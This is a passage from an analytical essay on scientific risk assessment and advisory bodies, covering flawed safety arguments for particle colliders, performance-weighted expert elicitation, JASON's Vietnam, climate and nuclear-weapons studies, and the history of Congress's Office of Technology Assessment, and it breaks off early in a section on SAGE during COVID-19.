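A few years earlier, physicists had found a flaw in the safety case for another machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. A key analysis in that case put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) counted about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the reported risk.

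The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they calculated that the risk was at most one in a trillion per year.

Ord and his colleagues put the general problem in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

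P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The second half of the formula is then 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million, so the total risk is about a hundred times the stated figure.

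*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. Mistakes also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of a 1954 American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

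The least certain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues used the LHC as an example, supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the machine and that its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it was too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the 2008 report.

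They may have set the standard too high. Many flaws in an argument leave its conclusion true, and correcting the Brookhaven argument produced an even lower limit. A physicist could reasonably put P(X|not A) for a collider far below 0.15%. But a safety report should state and defend that judgement, and Ellis and his colleagues did neither.

The correction matters only when the stated risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues note that it might raise a 10% risk only to 10.001%. It changes little for artificial intelligence, where *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of disaster as "very far from tiny".

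### Why a second argument helps

No argument can be certain, but a second one may still hold if the first is wrong. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in a million. With the same one-in-ten-thousand risk of an accident if both are wrong, this adds one in ten billion to the stated risk of one in a billion, an increase of about 10 percent.

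Arguments, like pumps, can fail together. If one failure in ten comes from a mistake that ruins both arguments, such as an error in a theory they share, the total rises to about eleven times the stated figure. The LHC group's case handled this problem well. If Hawking radiation did not occur, black holes would be more likely to keep their charge and stop in the Earth, and the argument from dense stars does not depend on Hawking radiation. The weakness was that a few closely connected physicists had checked the whole case. Ord and colleagues recommend that independent teams repeat the calculations, and that one team try to prove the danger while another assesses it.

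### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Fault trees often require probabilities that nobody has measured, so analysts ask experts to estimate them. Lewis and his colleagues accepted this practice, provided analysts clearly labelled the estimates. They noted that racetrack odds are also opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over time. But unlike bettors, who see thousands of races finish, reactor engineers have no comparable record of meltdowns to learn from.

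Structured expert elicitation collects separate numerical judgements from experts and combines them by a fixed rule. In the version devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer the real questions and also test questions from their field, to which the organiser knows the answers or will soon. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low.

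The organiser then calculates two scores for each expert. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the true answers this badly, or worse, by chance. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside such an expert's ranges from low to high. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well merely by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, though the organiser may set it to zero if calibration is too poor.

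The example below uses invented information scores and assumes that answers fall evenly on either side of the middle value.

| Expert | Answers outside the range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 51% |
| B | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 48% |
| C | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting. Equal weighting would give C's estimates a third of the total weight.

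*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examined 33 applications of the method from 2006 to early 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Panels weighted by performance were more accurate overall than equally weighted ones and gave narrower ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that weighting by performance reduced the error in the panels' middle estimates by 58% compared with combining the experts' middle values directly. Giving each expert's full range of estimates equal weight reduced it by 29%.

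Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators. Some of it is circular because the researchers used the same questions to weight the experts and to score the panel, which favors the weighted panel. The best test would use the questions the panel was convened to answer, but their answers seldom become known. Researchers instead weight the experts using some of the test questions and score the panel on the rest. The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this in 2008, leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage over equal weights.

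Cooke objected that leaving out a question favours the experts who got it wrong, because their weights rise when the remaining questions are used to predict it. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews several such attempts. Later tests that held back larger groups of questions have mostly favoured performance weights, though by less than comparisons that test the weights on the same questions used to set them. The advantage is probably real but modest. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", and a committee short of time may reasonably settle for equal weights. Reputation is no substitute for measured performance, since weights based on how often other scientists cite an expert have done only about as well as equal weights.

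Like the Brier score, Cooke's method is little help in checking forecasts of very rare accidents. Twenty questions can be enough to show that an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, but they are too few to show that an expert is wrong to give an accident a probability of one in a million.

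## Advising a single client in private: the JASON group

Harold Lewis chaired JASON, a group of academic scientists that works mainly for the Pentagon, before he led the 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study. The nuclear industry could read that review and answer it in print, but many JASON reports go only to the agency that paid for them.

JASON has between 30 and 60 members. Nearly all the early members were physicists, and biologists, chemists and computer scientists joined later. Members hold security clearances, keep their university posts and choose new members themselves. Non-profit organisations have handled the group's contracts, at first the Institute for Defense Analyses and now the MITRE Corporation. Because the group works under contract, it does not have to meet the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements for balanced membership and open meetings.

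Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, recalls how the group chose its topics in 1966, when he was an engineer at the institute and helped with its Vietnam work. Officials briefed the members during the academic year. The members picked problems they thought they could help with and worked on them together for about six weeks in the summer. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for each year's studies as a block, and Deitchman never knew it to turn down a topic. JASON therefore had nearly as much control over its charge as the scientists at Asilomar had. It later worked for civilian agencies too, including the Department of Agriculture and the Census Bureau, according to Physics World, and in 2017 it reported on AI.

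### A barrier across the supply routes

In 1966 North Vietnam was sending troops and supplies south through Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and American bombing had not stopped them. JASON members hoped to find an alternative to the bombing, and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara agreed to let them try.

*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) set out the scheme that August. William Nierenberg, a co-author, later chaired the climate committee that produced *Changing Climate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* describes two barriers, one against people on foot south of the border zone between North and South Vietnam, and one against vehicles in Laos. Aircraft would scatter small mines and battery-powered sensors, and bombers would attack wherever the sensors picked up movement. The group thought the military could perhaps install the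 system within "a year or so".

Deitchman remembers telling McNamara that the barrier had about one chance in twenty of success, though he was writing nearly forty years later and warns that his memory may be wrong. McNamara went ahead anyway, and on 15 September he appointed a general to build the barrier without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to comment on the study, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

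The group expected the barrier to cost about $800 million a year. By the cost-loss rule, a one-in-twenty chance of success justified a one-year trial only if success was worth more than $16 billion. The war was soon costing the United States over $20 billion a year. McNamara's gamble was defensible if success would have ended the war or greatly shortened it, but nobody had shown that it would.

The sensors were working by the end of 1967, so the group's timetable was only slightly optimistic. The Marines never finished the line below the border zone. The Air Force ran the system in Laos until the war there ended in 1973, while the North Vietnamese built new roads, fooled the sensors and moved anti-aircraft guns to the trail. In 1972 they still supplied a large offensive with tanks. Deitchman, who had helped to design the system, credits the sensors with helping to break the 1968 siege of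 Khe Sanh, a Marine base. Marine officers also praised the system.

The members got the engineering right, but the barrier's success depended on how the enemy would respond. They had foreseen countermeasures such as mine-sweeping and decoys, which would explain the low odds they gave it.

That summer the group also examined whether the bombing and the wider war of attrition were working. Deitchman contributed a short paper arguing that the United States could not win by attrition. The North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong, their guerrilla allies in the South, started most of the fighting, so they could limit their losses to what new recruits would replace. This judgement about human behaviour held up well, but it was unwelcome. McNamara's aide John McNaughton complained that the group had been unable to prove he had a winning strategy.

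### Four physicists on tactical nuclear weapons

*What is JASON?* (Dyson, 2003) traces another of the group's Vietnam studies to an informal party in 1966, where a senior officer with access to President Johnson suggested that the United States "toss in a nuke from time to time". Freeman Dyson could not tell whether the officer was joking. Deitchman had also heard officers say that "a few nukes" would permanently close the mountain passes into Laos.

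Dyson and three other JASON members studied what would happen if the United States used tactical nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) covers only strikes on military targets in the area of ground fighting. The four wanted to keep to technical analysis and avoid "political and moral judgments". They spent a total of three person-months on the study and called almost all their conclusions tentative.

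| Target | What nuclear weapons could do | What limited their value |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | About 100 casualties per strike in war games | Troops in small groups under trees were hard to find |
| Airfields | Quickly put all of North Vietnam's out of action | None noted; these were "ideal targets" |
| Bridges | Destroy them more surely than ordinary bombs | A new guided missile might do almost as well |
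| Forest trails | Block them with fallen trees | Workers could reopen many within a month or two |
| Supply lines in general | Replace about 12 ordinary bombing sorties with each weapon | A full campaign would need about 3,000 weapons a year |

War games had made the weapons look better than this, but the players fought campaigns lasting only a few days, with large forces massed in the open. Field trials were less encouraging. One reconnaissance plane found none of its targets in eight flights, and a slower plane found 31% of 72 targets. The estimate for the trails was rough. It assumed that each man could clear ten feet of trail a day, which Dyson and his colleagues admitted was a guess. At that rate, 50,000 men could clear about 95 miles a day. Since "a tree can only be blown down once", bombing the same stretch again would achieve little.

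The rest of the analysis covered how the enemy could retaliate. American forces were crowded into 14 bases containing about 70 target areas. About 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, could destroy nearly all of their ability to fight. The Soviet Union could easily spare that many. Dyson and his colleagues concluded that the United States would gain no decisive advantage from being the only side to use nuclear weapons, and would suffer great military harm if the enemy used them too.

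The study was less reliable where it had to guess what people would do. It predicted that a danger of guerrillas using nuclear weapons was likely to arise "in some degree" within 20 years in places such as Panama and South Africa, whatever the United States did in Vietnam. No guerrilla group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon since, though the prediction was too vague to be called clearly wrong. The military conclusions were never tested, because nobody used nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

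### Whether the nuclear study changed anything

The best evidence that the study had an effect comes from Deitchman, who returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966 and heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons. The four JASON members had presented their findings to the rest of the group at the end of that summer, months before the report was printed. Deitchman infers that McNamara stopped the talk or refused to consider the idea. Levi, in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, also says that officials shelved the option after the study, but concedes that nobody knows how seriously they had considered it.

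Deitchman could not remember anyone discussing the nuclear study when JASON members met McNamara. They talked mainly about the barrier. Lewis, who chaired the group at the time, later said the nuclear study had been no big deal. Government officials still considered using nuclear weapons after the study. Peter Hayes, who interviewed Deitchman, cited a February 1968 memorandum in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for planners to examine nuclear options at Khe Sanh. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that President Nixon's advisers reopened the question in 1969.

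The study reported that experts and the public already widely agreed that the political damage would outweigh any military gain. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) examines political and moral restraints on American leaders as well as military ones. No known document shows McNamara favouring nuclear strikes before the study or citing it afterwards. The study may have strengthened his existing view, but there is no good evidence that it changed a decision. The barrier study plainly changed one, since McNamara appointed a general within weeks of reading it.

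### Carbon dioxide

In April 1979, JASON members led by the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald completed a study of carbon dioxide and climate for the Department of Energy. They used their own simple model to calculate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, which they expected by about 2035, would warm the world by 2.4°C on average and the poles by 10 to 12°C. The White House science office wanted a second opinion, which became the Charney report.

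The average warming was a question of physics, and the group's answer is a little below the IPCC's current best estimate of 3°C. The polar figure looks too high for Antarctica, although the Arctic has warmed three to four times as fast as the global average.

JASON's predicted date for the doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, 2035, depended on how much fuel people would burn. JASON assumed consumption would keep growing roughly as it had before, but growth slowed after the oil shocks of the 1970s. By 2025 the concentration had risen by about half from its preindustrial level. If it keeps rising by two or three parts per million a year, it will still be about 100 parts per million short of doubling in 2035. The Charney panel avoided this kind of error by not forecasting fuel use.

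### Nuclear tests and ageing plutonium

In 1995, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, JASON studied whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without exploding any. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and experts from the weapons laboratories took part.

A thermonuclear weapon has a first stage, called the primary, which must release enough energy to set off the second. The weapon's margin is the difference between the energy designers expect from the primary and the minimum the second stage needs. The panel had high confidence in these margins for the weapons the country planned to keep. It also thought very small test explosions would add little, because they would not ignite the fusion gas that boosts a primary's yield.

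President Clinton endorsed a complete ban on nuclear tests days after the panel reported its conclusions. He publicly credited assurances from his energy secretary and the laboratory directors, so the study was probably one influence among several. Over the next 30 years, the government repeatedly judged its weapons reliable without testing them in nuclear explosions. This is good evidence that the weapons could be maintained without tests, but not direct proof that each one would work. When President Trump called for renewed testing in 2025, he cited other countries' programmes, not doubts about American weapons.

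In a 2006 study, the group examined how long the plutonium cores of primaries, called pits, would last. Plutonium is radioactive, and its decay slowly damages the metal. JASON concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026).

Twenty years later the evidence is mostly favourable. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that experiments before 2010 found no relevant deterioration, but later ones found some, including in artificially aged samples. It concludes that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes do not cast doubt on present performance. The United States made nearly all its pits before 1989, so most are at least 37 years old, well short of a century. The summary gives no new lifetime estimate but says updated assessments are expected by 2030.

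In 2019 the group had sounded more urgent. Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* quotes its letter asking the government to resume manufacture "as expeditiously as possible" while research on ageing continued. The two findings are compatible, because a pit factory takes many years to build and starting early insures against a serious fault being found later. The 2026 study still recommends establishing capacity that "may be needed".

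Both sides of the argument over new plutonium pits have quoted JASON selectively. The government used the 2019 letter to justify its production plans. On the other side, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) ran under a summary that called ageing "a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist". JASON had said that the problem was slow and did not yet affect performance.

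### Physics and human behaviour

In these studies, JASON did somewhat better on physical questions than on questions about human behaviour. Its judgements on sensors, warming, weapon margins and plutonium have held up so far, but it misjudged the growth of fuel use and probably the spread of nuclear weapons to guerrillas. It was, however, right about the war of attrition and right to doubt the barrier. In both cases the members asked how an intelligent opponent would defeat the plan, whereas the fuel-use forecast behind the 2035 date extended a trend.

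This small sample is also biased, because clients decide which reports the public sees, and an embarrassing mistake may still be in a safe.

### Who controls JASON

In 2002 ARPA, by then called DARPA, wanted JASON to admit members it had chosen. JASON refused and lost the agency's support, until a more senior Pentagon office took over the contract. The members had good reason to refuse, since a client that chooses its advisers can choose people who will agree with it. But a group whose members recruit their own friends and colleagues can become narrow, and outsiders can't easily correct that.

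Clients can put pressure on JASON without changing its membership. In spring 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew the group's contract, for reasons that even insiders found "obscure and uncertain", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Members of Congress from both parties objected. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, kept the group going with a contract that Defense Daily put at $5 million. In December Congress ordered the Pentagon to restore its arrangement with JASON (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

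NNSA also wanted a new pit factory. Its contract covered the plutonium study that led to the 2019 letter, so JASON endorsed the agency's plan within months of being rescued by it. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove capture, because there were sound reasons to build early. In 2026 JASON was again working for NNSA through MITRE, on a study that Congress had ordered. Its finding was much less convenient for the agency, whereas a captured group would probably have made the ageing of plutonium sound more alarming.

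### Candour and secrecy

Private advice has advantages. In 1966 JASON members could use secret data and tell officials during a war that their strategy was not working. Dyson and his colleagues could describe how guerrillas might drive a nuclear weapon into an American base, an account nobody would have wanted them to publish at the time.

But secrecy also kept out people who might have found mistakes. Dyson and his colleagues asked for professional experts to investigate their conclusions. The public could not read the study until 2003, 19 years after it was first requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. By contrast, within months a separate panel had checked the climate study's main physical claim and published the result.

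Secret data can justify withholding a report, but not conclusions that contain no secrets. In July 2026 NNSA released the unclassified summary of the plutonium study with all the text blanked out, citing the legal exemption meant to protect frank advice inside government. In *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the agency of trying to hide the findings. NNSA released the summary's text on 7 August but is still withholding the full report.

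## Advising a legislature: the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment

Like JASON, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had one client, but that client was a legislature whose members disagreed with one another, and OTA published most of its work. Congress created OTA in 1972 because many members felt unable to challenge the executive branch's experts. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Edward Bartlett complained as early as 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money".

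### From request to report

OTA took requests from congressional committee chairs, who could also ask on behalf of the minority party. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither party could outvote the other. The board decided which full assessments went ahead and approved each one before release.

The staff had more influence over OTA's agenda than this suggests. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a paper by a critic of OTA for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the agency's procedures in detail. It reports that OTA's analysts suggested topics to committees, which then "requested" them. It also reports that board meetings averaged less than an hour and that the board usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation.

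An earlier director, Russell Peterson, had gone further and drawn up OTA's own list of priorities, as the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* recounts. Members of Congress accused him of neglecting their committees' needs. The conflict was hard to avoid, because OTA risked losing Congress as its client if it chose its own questions, but could not warn of dangers that no committee had thought of if it only answered theirs.

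OTA had about 145 permanent staff. A small team wrote each assessment and contracted out large parts of the research. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the work, and up to 100 other outsiders might comment. The team decided which criticisms to accept, and panel members did not have to endorse the report, whereas members of a National Academies committee sign a common text. The team therefore did not have to negotiate every sentence, but readers could not assume that the panel agreed with the report.

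OTA set out policy options and their likely consequences instead of recommending one. In 1980, Congress considered requiring manufacturers to add traceable markers to explosives. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* reports that OTA found the markers could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost. Congress decided against the requirement. The manufacturers had wanted that result, but OTA's analysis meant lawmakers did not have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

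### Missile defence, 1984–1988

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee, to examine the most ambitious part of the idea, which was to destroy Soviet missiles from space with lasers or other beams while their engines were still burning.

A missile is a good target while its engines are burning, because its flame is easy to see and it has not yet released its warheads, of which it may carry ten. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and the Soviet Union could shorten that time. Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, put the burn time at five minutes for the largest Soviet missiles. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile the size of America's new MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried 25% less payload.

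A rough calculation shows why this was so important. Suppose a laser needs two seconds to destroy a missile (an invented figure), and the Soviet Union launches all 1,400 of its long-range land-based missiles at once. If they burn for five minutes, each laser can destroy 150, so ten lasers within range are enough. If they burn for 50 seconds, each laser can destroy only 25, so the defence needs 56 within range. The whole fleet would have to be several times larger, because most of the satellites would be over other parts of the world at any moment.

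The Soviet Union could also attack the satellites, build more missiles or rely on bombers and cruise missiles. Cities are so fragile that even a few warheads would be disastrous. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He left open whether a partial defence was worth having, because the answer depended on contested ideas about nuclear strategy.

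On 4 June 1984, Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked OTA's director, John Gibbons, to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon cited "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Los Alamos National Laboratory and William Nierenberg, who had just chaired the National Academies' climate committee, also criticized the paper. Some senators accused OTA of publishing secrets and asked the FBI to investigate, but it did not.

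Gibbons asked three people to review the paper and the Pentagon's critiques: Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research. All three praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it. Warner dismisses them as opponents of Reagan's programme, though he offers evidence only for Townes. He overlooks a better objection, that at least one reviewer had already helped with the work, since Carter thanks Kent in the acknowledgments. The reviewers also gave their verdicts by telephone, which left outsiders less to check than written reviews would have.

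Warner's complaints about procedure are stronger. The board did not have to approve short "background papers" like this one, and it had to authorise spending only above $30,000. The study cost $29,700. Senators and journalists still treated it as OTA's official verdict, and Gibbons read long passages aloud at a Senate hearing.

OTA followed it with two longer studies.

| Study | Time taken | Main judgement |
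|---|---|---|
| Carter's paper, 1984 | About a year at most | A near-perfect defence is too remote a prospect to guide policy |
| Full assessment, 1985 | 18 months | No system can protect the whole population, but a partial one could help protect American missiles |
| Follow-up, 1988 | About two years | The system might well fail catastrophically in its first real battle |

The second judgement, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*, was less negative about missile defence than OTA's critics had expected. The 1988 warning, the subject of a Los Angeles Times editorial, was based largely on concerns about software, because the system needed enormous programs that nobody could test under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

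More than forty years after Carter's paper, no country has a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack. The United States had spent about $30 billion on Reagan's programme by 1993. That year, two former directors of the programme wrote a defence of the investment, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). The money paid for a good deal of research, but the country never put a working laser defence in orbit. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new system, Golden Dome, which would also include weapons in space. Carter's conclusion has not been tested directly because nobody built the system he examined, but his argument about burn times still applies to any weapon that must hit missiles soon after launch.

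Carter was wrong on one of the paper's minor points, that missile defence was "of little importance" against the spread of nuclear weapons. He reasoned that new nuclear powers were unlikely to use long-range missiles against the United States. His literal prediction stands, because North Korea has never fired a missile at the United States, but in 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the American mainland. The few dozen American interceptors in Alaska and California exist mainly to stop such an attack. Carter had changed his mind by 2006, when he and Perry publicly urged the government to destroy a North Korean missile on its launch pad.

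### Lie detectors

OTA's review of polygraph testing had a clearer effect on the law. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find leakers and screen staff with access to secrets, and to penalise employees who refused the test. On 3 February a House committee asked OTA whether polygraphs worked. OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came out that November and, at the committee's request, covered only scientific validity, leaving out privacy, ethics and constitutional questions.

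OTA concluded that a polygraph records signs of stress but cannot reliably show whether the stress comes from lying. The problem is worse in screening, because very few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, and an agency gives it to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The test will flag nine of the spies and 999 honest people.

Congress temporarily stopped the expansion while it considered the evidence. It drew on OTA's findings again for the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors. OTA reported its findings before Congress decided, and Congress acted in line with them. OTA does not deserve all the credit, however, because lawmakers had other reasons to dislike the tests, including privacy.

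OTA's scientific findings on polygraph screening have also held up. A later National Academies review questioned the practice too, and in 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs on applicants and employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

### Why Congress closed it

In the 1994 elections, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut spending, and in 1995 they stopped funding OTA. Its critics gave four main reasons.

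OTA received $21.3 million in its last full year, about 1% of the budget for the legislative branch. Adjusted for inflation, its funding had peaked in 1992. A full assessment cost about $500,000 on average in the early 1980s, a lot for a report but little compared with the programmes Congress was deciding on. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed keeping the work at lower cost by moving most of OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cutting the budget to $15 million, but Congress left the transfer out of the final law.

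The complaint that OTA was slow is better founded. Full assessments took one to two years, and each Congress lasts only two. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often arrived well after the decision. A late report was no more useful to the committee that had requested it than an ignored one. OTA could work faster, as it did on polygraphs, and it also gave briefings and testimony while longer studies were under way. But its short papers could skip the bipartisan board approval that was supposed to protect the office, and one of them, Carter's, caused its worst political fight.

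A report that comes too late for one decision may still be useful for the next. In 1993 OTA described what an anthrax attack on Washington might do. OTA closed in 1995, but members of Congress cited the report at a hearing in November 2001, after someone had mailed anthrax to a Senate office.

The argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was weak. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, Senate Republicans argued in 1995 that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Yet the Senate's own appropriations committee said that OTA and the research service had quite different purposes and methods, and that merging them would harm the research service. Six years later, Congress started a pilot project in technology assessment at its audit office, GAO, which it would not have needed if other agencies had already been doing the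 same work.

Partisanship is harder to judge. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy dominated it. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's missile-defence work "pernicious and distorted". Warner counted about four opponents of Reagan's programme for every sympathiser on the 1985 assessment's advisory panel, of which Carter himself was a member. If the count is right, the panel was poorly balanced, though the report could still have been accurate. Gibbons added to the impression of partisanship in 1993 when he left to become President Clinton's science adviser.

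Some evidence points the other way. Critics on the left had called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. Warner himself thought its quality controls were as careful as those of comparable agencies. A 1993 study by the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the left-of-centre Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. Several senior Republicans tried to save it.

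None of the four complaints seems enough to explain the closure. The dispute over missile defence had peaked about a decade earlier, and Ron Packard, who led the case for closure in the House, admitted that OTA had "done a good job". A likelier explanation is that OTA was small, easy to cut and had few powerful supporters. It mainly served committee chairs, all of whom were new in 1995, and the House did not appoint its members to OTA's board that year. OTA might have survived the same complaints if it had served a wider group.

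### What Congress has instead

GAO's first technology assessment, on using fingerprints and similar identifiers at the border, appeared in November 2002, five months after the deadline Congress had set. GAO completed 16 assessments between 2002 and early 2020, about as many as OTA used to finish in a year. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff and plans to grow to as many as 140. The team can also audit government programmes, which OTA did not do, but no statute specifically gives it the job of technology assessment.

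No published study appears to measure what Congress lost by closing OTA. Congress asked more of the National Academies for a while after 1995, then went back to its earlier level, possibly because it had found substitutes or had stopped asking. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and that hearings fell by 63% over a similar period. Both declines cover years when OTA was still open, so they are little evidence of what its closure did. In a 1990 survey, half of congressional staff called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful", but this does not show that OTA's work improved laws.

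A researcher could compare how often Congress later had to correct laws on subjects that OTA had studied and on similar subjects that OTA had not. But congressional committees chose the subjects, so any difference might reflect the committees' interest in a subject more than OTA's advice.

The 2019 review did not assess whether to reopen OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, explained that Congress had chosen not to do so for some 25 years. That is a reason to doubt political support for reopening the office, but not evidence about whether it was needed. The panel instead recommended strengthening GAO's team and creating a science adviser for Congress. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* proposed making GAO's team permanent in law, and its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the adviser's office.

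Others want OTA itself back. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats supported a request for the same amount, according to the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). According to figures in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent that much on lobbying in 2025. Congressional staff now learn about AI partly from company briefings, much as Bartlett's colleagues relied on the scientists who were seeking the money.

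The Democrat Mark Takano introduced the latest bill on 29 October 2026 with the Republican Jay Obernolte and three other Democrats. It responds to the old complaints. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the new office would have to answer requests for technical help within 14 days, without waiting for its board. Any member could ask, so the office would serve a wider group of members than OTA did. The board would have to balance full assessments between the parties as far as practicable. Each year the director would report how many requests came from each party and how many were completed, and the board would publish the report. The office would also coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating work.

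FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* points out that the bill specifies no funding. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Takano's party will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

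## Advising in an emergency: scientific groups during COVID-19

In March 2020, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had to advise British ministers while COVID-19 infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay meant an epidemic about four times as large. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, could spend a year or two on a full report. SAGE later published its minutes, and a public inquiry questioned its members and the ministers they advised, so outsiders can trace who knew what and when.

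### From hospital data to ministers

SAGE has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser picks experts suited to each emergency. Patrick Vallance, who held that post in 2020, chaired the meetings with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on decision-making, counts 105 meetings in two years and more than 350 scientists who took part or contributed.

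Hospitals and laboratories reported tests, admissions and deaths. University teams put these figures into computer models of how the virus spread. SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers, compared the teams' results and agreed on a view, which SAGE combined with advice from virologists, doctors and behavioural scientists. SAGE's minutes were its official advice, and Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person.

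SAGE received very little information from ministers in return. Vallance and Whitty avoided telling the group what ministers had discussed, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them guessing at the government's aims. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural scientists, told the Inquiry that their advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". John Edmunds, a modeller, said that he and his colleagues had spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because it was not clear to him that ministers would accept anything so radical. Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, who had written their own remit, SAGE's modellers had to infer part of theirs, and they inferred it too narrowly.

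### The doubling-time error

An epidemic's doubling time is the number of days it takes to double in size. If cases rise from N₁ to N₂ in t days, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

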